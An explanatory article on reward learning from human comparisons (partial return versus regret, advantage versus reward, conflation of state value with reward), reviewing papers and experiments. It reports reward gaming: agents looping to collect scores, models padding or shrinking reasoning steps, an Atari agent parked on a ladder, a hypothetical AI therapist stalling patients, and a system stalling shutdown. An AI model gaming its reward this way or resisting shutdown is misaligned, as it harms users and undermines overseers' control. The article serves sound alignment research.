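Under partial return, labels comparing equally long segments also can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, even when labellers make errors. If both segments have $n$ steps, adding $c$ points to every step adds $nc$ to both scores, so neither their difference nor any label probability changes. Changing the grid's reward from −1 to +1 per move therefore doesn't affect the labels, but the agent should now avoid the goal, because it stops earning points when it gets there. The constant is harmless only if all attempts last equally long or never end.

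Regret labels do change when the reward per move changes from −1 to +1. For an agent beside the goal, entering the goal has a regret of 0 at −1 per move. At +1 per move, with a discount factor of 0.9, entering earns one point while wandering forever is worth 10, so entering has a regret of 9.

As a partial remedy for partial return, Knox and colleagues suggest setting the reward after a task ends to zero and including segments that finish early. When labellers compare a van that arrives after one move with one that arrives after three, the penalty for each move affects their answers. The remedy assumes that labellers consider the time after the task worthless. That assumption is wrong if finishing early frees the agent for other useful work.

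#### The discount factor in one-step segments

Suppose one action earns a point immediately and ends the task, while another earns nothing now and 3 points on the next step. Waiting is the better choice with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it worth 2.7 points, but the worse one with a discount factor of 0.2, which makes it worth 0.6. A labeller who compares these single actions by partial return prefers the immediate point in both cases, because discounting starts only with the second step. A labeller who judges regret would prefer waiting in the first case and the immediate point in the second.

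Developers of language models don't need a discount factor as long as they treat each response as a complete task. If they want to use the same labels to train a model for long conversations, partial return gives them no way to infer how much weight to give later turns.

### How errors help partial return

Economists distinguish ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, from cardinal utility, which also measures the gaps between them. Deciding whether to gamble requires cardinal utility, because the choice depends on how much better winning is than playing safe and how much worse losing is.

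Labellers who judge partial return without error reveal only the ranking of segments. If they make errors according to the logistic formula, they also reveal the size of the gaps between scores, because they make more errors when two scores are close. If we divide the numbers in the gamble by ten, so that it wins 1.1 points or loses 1, labellers prefer the win to the safe action 75.0% of the time and the safe action to the loss 73.1% of the time. The gap between the win and the safe action is therefore the larger one, so the gamble is worthwhile. With a prize of 0.9, the first figure falls to 71.1%, and the gamble is no longer worthwhile.

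At the original scale, the errors are too rare to be very useful. About one label in 60,000 favours the safe action over the win when the prize is 11, compared with one in 8,100 when it is 9.

The system also has to know how labellers' errors depend on the gaps in reward. Suppose labellers prefer the win to the safe action 99% of the time and the safe action to the loss 70% of the time, and the gamble loses five times for every win. Under the logistic formula, the first gap is 5.4 times the second, so the gamble is worthwhile. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the ratio is 4.4 and it is not. Comparing the win directly with the loss could distinguish these two formulas, but more labels do not always help. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the best policy can remain undetermined even when only two formulas are possible.

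Labellers' error rates may also reflect how easy a difference is to notice rather than how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Labellers would almost always choose the corrected response in both cases, so the standard formula would treat the two corrections as equally important.

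*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that in the extreme case, where labellers' attention and default leanings can vary freely from pair to pair, any reward function can explain any set of label frequencies. In practice, developers still fit the standard formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this produces the closest approximation the formula allows, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

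### What comparisons leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Its results for comparisons assume that labellers judge the sum of rewards and that the system is given the discount factor.

| What labellers compare | Errors | What remains undetermined |
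|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Logistic | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete attempts | Logistic | Reward shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Segments of any length | None | The scale of the rewards, and in some tasks everything except their order and which are zero |
| Lotteries over complete attempts | None | Scale, reward shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |

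The first row is consistent with the problem with constants because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, including a single step and an empty segment. Such a comparison shows whether a step is better than nothing, which fixes the constant.

Reward shaping adds the change in some function of the state, $\Phi$, to the reward of each step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

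Over a complete attempt, the intermediate terms cancel and only the starting value remains. The total reward of every attempt from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. On the grid, if $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal and $\gamma=1$, steps towards the goal now have a reward of 0 and steps away have −2, but the shortest route is still the best.

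Skalse and colleagues study an agent that chooses actions with probabilities based on their advantages. Its behaviour cannot reveal reward shaping, or how an action's reward is divided among its possible results. The paper does not analyse regret labels, but they have the same limitations because they too depend only on advantages. For example, they can't distinguish a gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10 from an action that always earns 0.5.

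A learned reward of 0.5 for both results is harmless while the odds stay even. If the chance of winning falls to one in ten, the gamble is worth −7.9 points, but a system with that learned reward will keep gambling. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the new environment behaves differently. Partial-return labels with logistic errors could have revealed the separate values of winning and losing. Regret labels are therefore better for identifying the best actions in one environment, but not necessarily for learning what the labeller values in another.

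### Choosing among imperfect policies

Identifiability concerns optimal policies, but real systems usually end up with imperfect ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. This requires knowing which actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only ordinal comparisons of responses can always select the best achievable language model. In their example, one model improves the answers to two prompts by 0.2 points each, while another avoids a medical error on a third prompt, an improvement of 100 points. The first model wins two of the three comparisons but is much worse overall. Asking people to judge regret wouldn't help, because regret and partial return give the same labels when comparing two single responses to the same prompt.

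Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion even for unlimited, error-free labels. They describe a language model as choosing among strategies without always knowing which one a prompt needs. The best strategy overall can then lose most individual comparisons. They suggest that backtracking, where a model revises its reasoning partway through, is one such strategy. It can help solve a hard problem but looks wasteful on an easy one. When they used Gemini 2.0 Pro as a simulated labeller on 50 maths and reasoning questions, it usually preferred a correct answer without backtracking to one with it.

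In theory, a small amount of cardinal data can prevent the worst of these losses. Whitfill and Slocum collected such data across more than 25,000 pairs of responses by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Models trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on ordinary labels. Some improvement was to be expected, since only the models trained on amounts had been trained on the kind of answer they had to predict.

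### How the models perform with limited data

#### Simulated labels

Knox and colleagues tested both preference models on 100 random variants of the delivery task, with different maps and rewards. Each model labelled the same pairs of three-step segments, and the system learned from each set of labels using the model that produced it. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks ended with a near-optimal policy.

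| Number of labels | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret model did better at every size, with or without errors in the labels. Each model had labellers who followed it perfectly, so the experiment measures how useful each kind of label is, not how people judge. The advantage depended on segment length. With error-free labels on 20-step segments, the two models did about equally well, with partial return sometimes slightly ahead.

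In another experiment, the researchers added squares where the agent won or lost points with equal probability. They tested four combinations of prizes and losses, each on ten tasks with 3,000 labels per task. Learning from regret labels always led to near-optimal policies. With error-free labels, partial return failed in two of the four combinations. When the agent could win 100 points or lose 1,000, partial return succeeded once the labels contained errors. When it could win 1,000 or lose 50, partial return failed in all ten tasks with or without errors. With gaps this large, labellers who follow the logistic formula almost never make an error on the pairs that matter, so 3,000 labels may contain little information about the gaps.

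#### Human labels

The researchers also divided the 1,812 human labels from the delivery study into smaller sets and learned a reward function from each. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With fewer labels, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant for sets of about 90 and 36 labels, but not for sets of about 18 (p = 0.08).

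Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra labels to help it. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1, partial return scored −12.7 on the first 1,437 labels, while regret scored 0.999. Both scores were the same on the full dataset when only the pairs with segments that finished early were removed. Without these pairs, the problem with constants was serious enough in practice to produce a policy far worse than random driving.

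### The assumptions behind the case for regret

The most important assumption is that labellers recognise optimal behaviour. The proof requires them to rank optimal segments above all others, so they must already have identified the best actions. Labellers who judge partial return don't need to do this, because the machine can do the planning. A beginner at chess can tell who won a game but often can't tell whether a quiet move was the best one. A system trained on a beginner's regret labels may therefore learn a reward function that makes mediocre moves optimal. This is a serious limitation if the agent is meant to outperform its labellers.

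Regret can be useful even when people don't meet this assumption perfectly. Knox and colleagues made the best routes in the delivery task hard to find, and learning from the human labels with the regret model still produced better policies. But the task was small, and its reward function had only six numbers to estimate. The task also involved no chance, so the results don't show whether labellers ignore luck.

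The system must also calculate regret, which it can do exactly only if it knows how the environment works and finds the best policy for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a set of policies prepared in advance, but learning was still slower than with partial return.

Wrongly assuming that labels reflect regret may also lead to worse results than wrongly assuming that they reflect partial return, as it did in the simulated tasks. Knox and colleagues find this less worrying because people in their study did not appear to judge partial return. This reason is weaker when labellers are told to judge only what happens in a clip.

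## When judgements of decisions are read as reward

The designers of most systems make the opposite mistake. They assume that labellers add up the rewards in a segment, although people in the delivery study also considered where the van started and ended. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues work out what a system built on this assumption learns if its labellers actually judge regret. They wanted to know why the standard method works so well even though its assumption describes people poorly.

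### One fit, two interpretations

A single formula covers both preference models. It gives each step a score, $g$, and adds up the scores in each segment:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} g \;-\; \sum_{\sigma_2} g\right)}}$$

If labellers judge partial return, $g$ is the reward function, and if they judge regret, it is the advantage. The fitting procedure is the same in both cases, so a system trained on regret labels learns an estimate of the advantage. Its developers call this estimate a reward model and train an agent to maximise the total score it assigns.

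Suppose an agent moves along a row of three squares, with the goal at one end. It loses a point for each move. If it moves away from the goal when it is already on the farthest square, it hits a wall and stays where it is.

| Square | Move | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Towards the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Far | Into the wall | −1 | −1 |
| Near | Towards the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Near | Away from the goal | −1 | −2 |

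With unlimited regret labels on single moves, the fitted scores match the last column, apart from a constant that the labels leave open.

### Why an exact advantage does no harm

If the constant is zero, the agent still learns the right behaviour. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all the others are negative. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can never collect more than 0 in total, and it can always collect exactly 0 by choosing a best action at every step. Every state therefore has a value of 0 under the mistaken reward, and the action value reduces to the immediate score:

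$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The same actions are best under the mistaken reward and the true one. The discount factor in this second stage makes no difference, because it only multiplies zero.

Reward shaping leads to the same conclusion. If the shaping formula uses the state value as its function of the state, the shaped reward is $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, and its average over chance is the advantage. For the move away from the near square, this gives −1 − 2 + 1 = −2, as in the table. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that this kind of shaping preserves optimal policies, and singled out the state value as an especially good choice of function. With it, the agent no longer has to look ahead, because the immediate reward contains all the information needed to choose an action.

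Knox and colleagues confirmed that this speeds up learning by training agents on 100 random grids with a standard trial-and-error algorithm. Agents learned faster from scores fitted to 100,000 error-free regret labels than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage. The researchers had tuned the algorithm on ten of the fitted score functions, which may have favoured those scores over the true reward. Choosing the highest-scoring action in each state worked better than any trained agent, so the reinforcement learning stage was unnecessary.

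The shaping argument also covers labellers who compare each action with what an imperfect agent would do on average, as in the belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues. Their scores are the true reward shaped by the value of the policy they imagine. But the argument does not cover every definition of regret. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes the optimal advantage from negative regret, defined as $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the behaviour. Under this definition, even the best action has a negative score if the agent is likely to make mistakes later. Treating such scores as reward would add a penalty in every state that the agent handles badly, which could change the best route.

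### Loops that pay and loops that cost

Real systems learn only an approximation, and the constant part of the error is the most dangerous. Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to every score in the table. Going straight to the goal from the far square now earns 3 points and ends the task, whereas pushing against the wall earns half a point each time and can be repeated forever.

The advantage and the true reward differ only by shaping, so adding a constant to either changes the best policy in the same way. Here the constant turns a loss of one point per move into a gain of half a point, whereas any constant below 1 would have left the best policy unchanged.

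A constant can also make an agent finish too early. If each move earns a point and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent should stay away from the goal, because entering it has an advantage of −9, while moving around forever has an advantage of 0 at every step. If the fit subtracts 2 from every score, moving around forever has a discounted total of −20 and entering the goal has a total of −11, so the agent now heads for the goal.

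Estimation errors can also vary from state to state, so Knox and colleagues look at loops, segments that start and end in the same state. In a task without chance or discounting, an agent that finds a loop with a positive total score can repeat it forever and has no reason to finish. If every loop has a negative total, finishing is the only way to stop losing points. One can therefore predict when an agent that treats the scores as reward will do worse than one that picks the highest-scoring action, whose choices don't change when a constant is added to every score.

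| Best loop under the learned scores | The agent should finish | The agent should never finish |
|---|---|---|
| Gains points | Treating scores as reward does worse | Treating scores as reward does as well or better |
| Loses points | Treating scores as reward does as well or better | Treating scores as reward does worse |

The table in the paper has the two methods the other way round. This contradicts the paper's own explanation and is probably a slip.

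To test the prediction, the researchers used 90 grids of at most ten squares. In 60 the agent should finish, and in the other 30 it should keep moving forever. Simulated labellers judged regret, with or without errors, and provided 10, 100 or 1,000 labels on segments of one or two steps, which made 1,080 runs. The two methods performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those the difference went in the predicted direction, and in the other two both methods were close to optimal.

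The result is strong evidence that loops explain the differences on these grids, but weaker evidence of how often differences would arise elsewhere, because the grids were tiny. The test was also not fully independent, because the researchers formed the hypothesis by analysing 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. They do not know what makes the best loop positive or negative in a given run, so developers cannot tell in advance which way the bias will go.

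### Continuing the segment after the end

The partial remedy for partial-return labels also works here. If segments continue after the task ends and each extra step scores zero, comparisons between segments in which the task ends at different times can reveal the constant.

For example, one three-step segment starts on the near square, enters the goal and stays there for two steps. Another starts on the far square, reaches the goal in two steps and stays there for one. Both have zero regret, so labellers split evenly between them. If the fit adds a constant $c$ to every real move, the first segment scores $c$ and the second scores $2c$. The scores must be equal to match the even split, so $c$ must be 0.

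The zero is easier to justify for regret labels than for partial return. An agent that has finished the task has no choices left, so it cannot choose worse than the best option, even if the labeller values the time afterwards.

Knox and colleagues tested the remedy on 30 random grids with three-step segments. Agents that treated the scores as reward performed poorly without the extra steps and much better with them. The extra steps also moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not exactly to zero, and the remaining errors could still give a loop a positive or negative total reward. They describe the extra steps as an uncommon change to how developers collect data, and conclude that the standard assumption works in tasks of varying length only with this change.

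They also tried subtracting the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state. This makes the maximum zero, and on the 90 small grids it removed every difference between the two methods. They advise against it because it can do damage if the labels actually reflect partial return. On the row of squares, the fitted scores would then be −1 for every move, and the subtraction would turn them all into 0, leaving the agent no reason to go to the goal.

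An older solution is to make every attempt equally long. Christiano and colleagues removed all episodes whose length depended on the agent's behaviour. They penalised simulated robots for falling over instead of making them start again, and they never signalled to Atari agents that a game had ended. They gave a different reason, that an ending reveals something about the task that the agent should learn only from labels. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths are common partly because the standard method performs poorly without them.

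Developers can check for this kind of bias with a pair of tasks in *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic environments. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states or enter a third, which ends the task. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method biased towards finishing does well when rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1, so testing on only one task could make a biased method look good.

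Knox and colleagues end by warning that their findings do not make the partial return model safe to trust. Even with the extra steps, learning often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing. They considered the warning especially important because RLHF was then the main safeguard for language models.

### A whole reply as one action

*Turn-PPO* (2025) formalizes a view of conversation in which a language model's whole reply is one action and the conversation so far is the state. The user's answer leads to the next state.

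Knox and colleagues point out that the scores from standard training on comparisons of single replies can be interpreted as rewards or as advantages. If they are rewards, the developers have assumed that labellers judge partial return and have set the discount factor to zero without stating a reason, although rewards in a conversation would normally accumulate over many turns. If they are advantages, the developers don't need to assume a discount factor of zero, because the best reply is the one with the highest advantage, whatever weight the labeller gives to later turns.

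The loss, data, training code and resulting model are identical under both interpretations. The advantage interpretation only explains more coherently why the method works.

The constant doesn't matter for single replies either. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use a common training algorithm that samples a group of replies to each prompt (16 in their case) and subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. Replies scoring 3, 5 and 10 become −3, −1 and 4, and so would replies scoring 103, 105 and 110. This difference is also called the "advantage", but it compares a reply with the average reply, not the best one.

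Which interpretation is correct depends on what labellers do, and the delivery experiments can't show what they do when they judge text. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that regret is the more natural interpretation because people judge a reply against alternatives they imagine, but it doesn't measure how people judge. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, people gave a misleading chatbot and a more honest one almost the same rating until they learned whether the product was suitable. Labels given straight after a reply can therefore measure, at best, how good the reply seemed to someone who didn't know its consequences, which is not the same as its exact advantage.

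### Conversations of many turns

The two interpretations lead to different training methods when developers want a model to plan ahead. Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. The model can guess what the user means, which ends the conversation and is worth 5 points on average, or it can ask a question. Asking loses one point for the user's effort, but then lets the model give the right answer, which is worth 10.

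| Reply | Reward | Advantage | Advantage + 5 | Advantage − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess straight away | 5 | −4 | 1 | −9 |
| Ask the useful question | −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Then give the right answer | 10 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Then ask a needless question | −1 | −1 | 4 | −6 |

The best plan is to ask once and then answer, for a total reward of 9. If the learned scores are true rewards, a discount factor of zero makes the model guess, because guessing earns 5 immediately and asking earns −1. The developers would have to raise the discount factor to make the model ask.

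If the scores are advantages, a discount factor of zero is already right. Raising it to make the model look further ahead can worsen the model's behaviour, because a constant added to every score then affects its choices. With a discount factor of one and 5 points added to every score, each needless question earns 4 points, so the model keeps asking and never answers. With 5 points subtracted instead, asking and then answering scores −10 while guessing scores −9, so the model guesses.

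Real reward models can have a worse version of this problem. Labellers usually compare replies to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt and they would still fit the labels equally well. If training adds up scores across a conversation, the model can gain by steering the user towards subjects where the constant happens to be high. Extending segments past the end doesn't help with ordinary data, because single replies to one prompt don't include conversations that end at different times.

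#### Scores that depend on length

Adding up scores can easily go wrong when language models are trained on mathematical reasoning. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models with a separate score for each step of a solution. When they added up the scores, the models learned to produce high-scoring steps of preliminary thinking and never solve the problem, and training collapsed almost immediately. Training was much more stable when they used the lowest score among the remaining steps instead, because extra steps could no longer raise the total. They also saw models shrink their solutions to a single step or none.

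*ScalePRM* (2025) also reports failures in both directions. Solutions gained more and more steps when the reward combined a verdict on the whole solution with the average step score. Another method, which divided step rewards by the number of steps, reduced solutions to a single step. These results closely parallel the loops on the grid but do not test them directly, because the step scores in these studies measured whether a step was correct, not which of two segments people preferred.

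Averaging scores over a conversation removes a constant that is the same for every reply. Baldo and colleagues averaged scores when training a model to act as a counsellor over up to four replies, with another language model playing the patient. The reward model's score kept rising, but quality on a separate counselling benchmark rose at first and then fell, just as it had when they trained on single replies. Averaging also makes a serious mistake count for less in a longer conversation. If a conversation has one reply with an advantage of −4, its mean is −4, but adding three faultless replies raises the mean to −1.

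#### Scores that include the future

Several recent methods instead give each reply a score that includes its later effects. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) use an action value for the model's current policy as the score. They train a second model on complete conversations to predict the eventual reward after each reply, then run ordinary single-reply training with this prediction as the reward. They prove that if the new policy improves the expected score of the next reply in every state, it also improves the whole conversation.

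This is close to the advantage interpretation. The action value is the advantage plus the value of the current state, which is the same for every reply to a prompt and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average. However, the comparison is with the current policy rather than the best one, so the researchers have to repeat the process as the model improves.

They compared it with single-reply training, which used a discount factor of zero, on six simulated negotiation tasks. Looking ahead gave a higher average return in five of them. The largest gain was from 0.58 to 0.70, in a game about dividing a set of objects, while the gain in a task about selling used goods was only from 0.54 to 0.55. In the sixth task, where campers divide supplies, looking ahead returned 0.45 and single-reply training returned 0.46. The rewards came from the deals the models reached, so the experiment supports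 planning ahead but doesn't show what human labels mean.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes even closer to the formula that covers both preference models. Its agent works with a simulated user for up to ten rounds to write a piece of code. The system compares pairs of complete conversations about the same task by their results and fits a score for each turn. The paper writes the loss first with rewards and then with advantages, changing nothing else in the formula. Apart from luck, rewards and advantages rank complete conversations from the same start in the same order, so such labels can't show which one the system has learned. Zhou and colleagues treat the learned score as an advantage and train each turn separately.

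The agent completed 40.4% of the programming tasks, compared with 34.4% for a method that learned from whole conversations without scoring individual turns. When the researchers stopped dividing each turn's score by the number of word pieces in that turn, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter and its success rate fell to 3.6%, below the 22.4% it achieved before any training.

Choosing how many future turns a score should cover is still a practical compromise. In a document-writing task, Wu and colleagues found that scores based on one to three simulated future turns worked better than scores for the immediate reply, and that simulating more turns within that range generally helped. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) also simulates a limited number of turns, because the change after a single turn can miss delayed effects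 on the user, while the result of a long conversation mixes the effects of one reply with those of later ones.

Learning such scores from people would require labels on longer stretches of conversation, but *MUSIC* (2025) finds that standard preference datasets mostly contain pairs that differ only in the final turn. Knox and colleagues note that choosing the reply with the highest learned advantage would extend naturally to segments of several turns. Recovering a reward function from regret labels would be harder, because the system would have to calculate regret for whole conversations.

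## When the means to a goal are learned as the goal

An AI assistant sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to explain why the assistant needs to know her reason. If Alice enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream but cares about her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. It will never do that if it assumes she chose vegetables for their taste.

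In the second case, health is a terminal goal, which Alice wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, which she wants only for what it leads to. Similarly, Marklund and Van Roy point out that a labeller whose only goal is to win at chess may often choose clips in which the opponent loses a queen. In reinforcement learning terms, winning has a high reward, while being a queen ahead has no reward but a high state value. A learned reward function that mixes reward with state value conflates terminal and instrumental goals.

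A system that treats exact advantages as rewards still learns the best behaviour, but one that treats state values as rewards can learn the worst behaviour available, even though advantages and state values are closely related.

### Measuring conflation

Marklund and colleagues define conflation with a formula. A learned reward function $\hat{r}$ conflates the labeller's reward function $r$ with the state value $V^*$ if

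$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

for some positive number $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, is the weight on state value. At $\beta = 1$, the system has learned state value and nothing else. The numbers $c$ and $k$ allow for a different scale and zero point, neither of which affects the best policy here because the tasks in the paper never end.

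Total reward in an endless task can be infinite, so the paper measures a policy by its average reward per step. To compute a state's value, it subtracts the best achievable average from each future reward.

### A stepping stone that costs a point

The paper's main example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward, $M$. In the common state, the agent can stay or try to move to the stepping stone, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move to the goal. From the goal, it always returns to the common state.

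Suppose $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always tries to move on needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state, so a full round takes 102 steps. It earns 19 points per round, or 0.19 per step. An agent that stays on the stepping stone loses a point at every step, which is the lowest possible average.

Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the stepping stone +1 instead of −1. A full round earns 21 points, or 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. An agent trained on this reward function will therefore stay there and never reach the goal.

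State value produces a stronger version of the same error. An agent on the stepping stone collects −1 and then 20 before it returns to the common state. Subtracting the average of 0.19 for each of those two steps leaves 18.63, the stepping stone's value relative to the common state, which the table sets to 0. The same calculation gives 19.81 for the goal.

| Reward function (common state, stepping stone, goal) | Average when always moving on | Average when staying on the stepping stone |
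|---|---|---|
| True reward (0, −1, 20) | 0.19 | −1 |
| Stepping stone overrated (0, 1, 20) | 0.21 | 1 |
| 10% conflation (0, 0.96, 19.98) | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| State value (0, 18.63, 19.81) | 0.38 | 18.63 |

In every row, the goal ranks above the stepping stone. The agent still stays on the stepping stone because it can collect the reward there at every step, whereas it can reach the goal only about once in 102 steps. It would earn more true reward by never leaving the common state, where it would average 0.

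### How little conflation is enough

The paper's first theorem shows that in this three-state task, any fixed degree of conflation, however small, will make the agent stay on the stepping stone forever if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. For 10% conflation, the proof uses a goal worth more than 900 points and a chance of leaving below one in 30, but the table shows that a 20-point goal can be enough.

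The threshold for other versions of the task follows from comparing the two averages.

| Goal reward | Average wait in the common state | Conflation needed to keep the agent on the stepping stone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 steps | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 steps | 1.1% |
| 20 | 2 steps | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2 steps | 57% |

How long the agent must wait to return to the goal matters much more than the size of the goal's reward. If the agent can return quickly, it gives up on the goal only if the learned reward consists mostly of state value.

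The error the theorem describes can be large even when the percentage of conflation is small, because that percentage is applied to a large state value. With a goal worth 1,000 points, the stepping stone has a state value of 979, so 1.1% conflation raises its learned reward from −1 to about 10.

### How ordinary fitting learns state value

The second theorem explains how a system could learn state value. It assumes that labellers judge bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in the segment plus the value they expect from the final state. The system is designed as if labellers only added up rewards, as in the standard method, and it gives each state a single reward regardless of the action. Labellers compare two possible single steps from the same state.

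Both segments start in the same state, so its reward cancels and the predicted label depends only on the rewards of the states where the segments end. The labeller judged those end states by their value. With unlimited labels, the fitted reward function therefore equals state value plus a constant, provided the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain. The theorem applies to any task of this kind, not just the three-state one.

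An agent can get stuck before reaching the goal even when the labels are sensible. In the three-state task, labellers prefer reaching the stepping stone to remaining in the common state in all but about one in 120 million comparisons. They prefer moving from the stepping stone to the goal over staying put 77% of the time. No realistic dataset could measure the first gap accurately, because it would contain no comparisons in which labellers preferred the common state, but the agent can get stuck without an accurate estimate. If the system learns from the second comparison that the goal scores 1.19 points higher than the stepping stone, the agent will stay on the stepping stone once that state scores 0.012 points higher than the common state.

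The third theorem combines these results. If the system learns from such comparisons in the three-state task, the agent ends up with the worst possible average whenever

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the theorem applies if the goal is worth only slightly more than 1.01 points. The agent should go to the goal only if it is worth more than one point, so the theorem covers almost every version of the task in which the agent should go there.

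Marklund and colleagues add, without proof, that longer segments would lead the system to learn a mixture of reward and value, and that this would cause severe misalignment. Reward counts at every step of a segment while the final state's value counts only once, so longer segments should reduce the weight on value, possibly below the threshold in some tasks.

### Tasks where an agent could get stuck

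Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Marklund and colleagues' examples from practice date from 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their paper that a video of this agent shows the learned reward rising as it climbs. This suggests conflation but doesn't prove it, because a reward model could overrate the ladder for other reasons. In *Private Eye*, an agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding.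 It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute partly to a different error, in which the reward model seemed to reward almost catching the suspect.

Designers have made similar mistakes when writing reward functions by hand. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances and collect reward indefinitely, which is possible only if the reward for approaching the goal is larger than any penalty for moving away.

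The paper's other examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist is meant to treat people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for gradually longer periods. Its reward model, trained on comparisons of therapists' transcripts, rewards getting a patient to hold out for a minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI keeps asking for one-minute exercises and never moves on to longer ones. The danger depends on how developers set up the training. If each cure immediately brought a new patient, the wait between rewards would be short, and slight conflation of the means with the goal might do no harm.

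Marklund and colleagues also describe a system that its operator wants to shut down. Steps towards shutdown have a high value to the operator, so a conflated reward function rewards them. The system can't get any more reward once it is off, so it has a reason to keep preparing for shutdown without completing it. This incentive comes from the operator's wish to turn the system off, whereas the more familiar argument is that an AI system might resist shutdown because it has to be running to achieve its other goals.

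### Why advantage is harmless and state value is not

One might expect conflation to be harmless because reward shaping also rewards progress towards a goal. But reward shaping subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. In an endless task where reward depends only on the state, the advantage is

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s) - r_* + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s)$$

where $r_*$ is the best achievable average reward. The next table gives the numbers for the three-state task.

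| State and action | True reward | State value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, try to move on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Stepping stone, move on | −1 | 18.63 | 0 |
| Stepping stone, stay | −1 | 18.63 | −1.19 |
| Goal, return to the common state | 20 | 19.81 | 0 |

State value depends only on the state, so it gives the same score to an agent that stays on the stepping stone and one that moves on. Advantage also depends on the action, and it penalises staying.

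Subtracting the value of the starting state matters more than taking the action as an input. Action values also depend on the action, but they don't include this subtraction. If the system used them as rewards, the agent would still get stuck, because staying on the stepping stone would earn 17.44 per step, while always moving on would average only 0.38.

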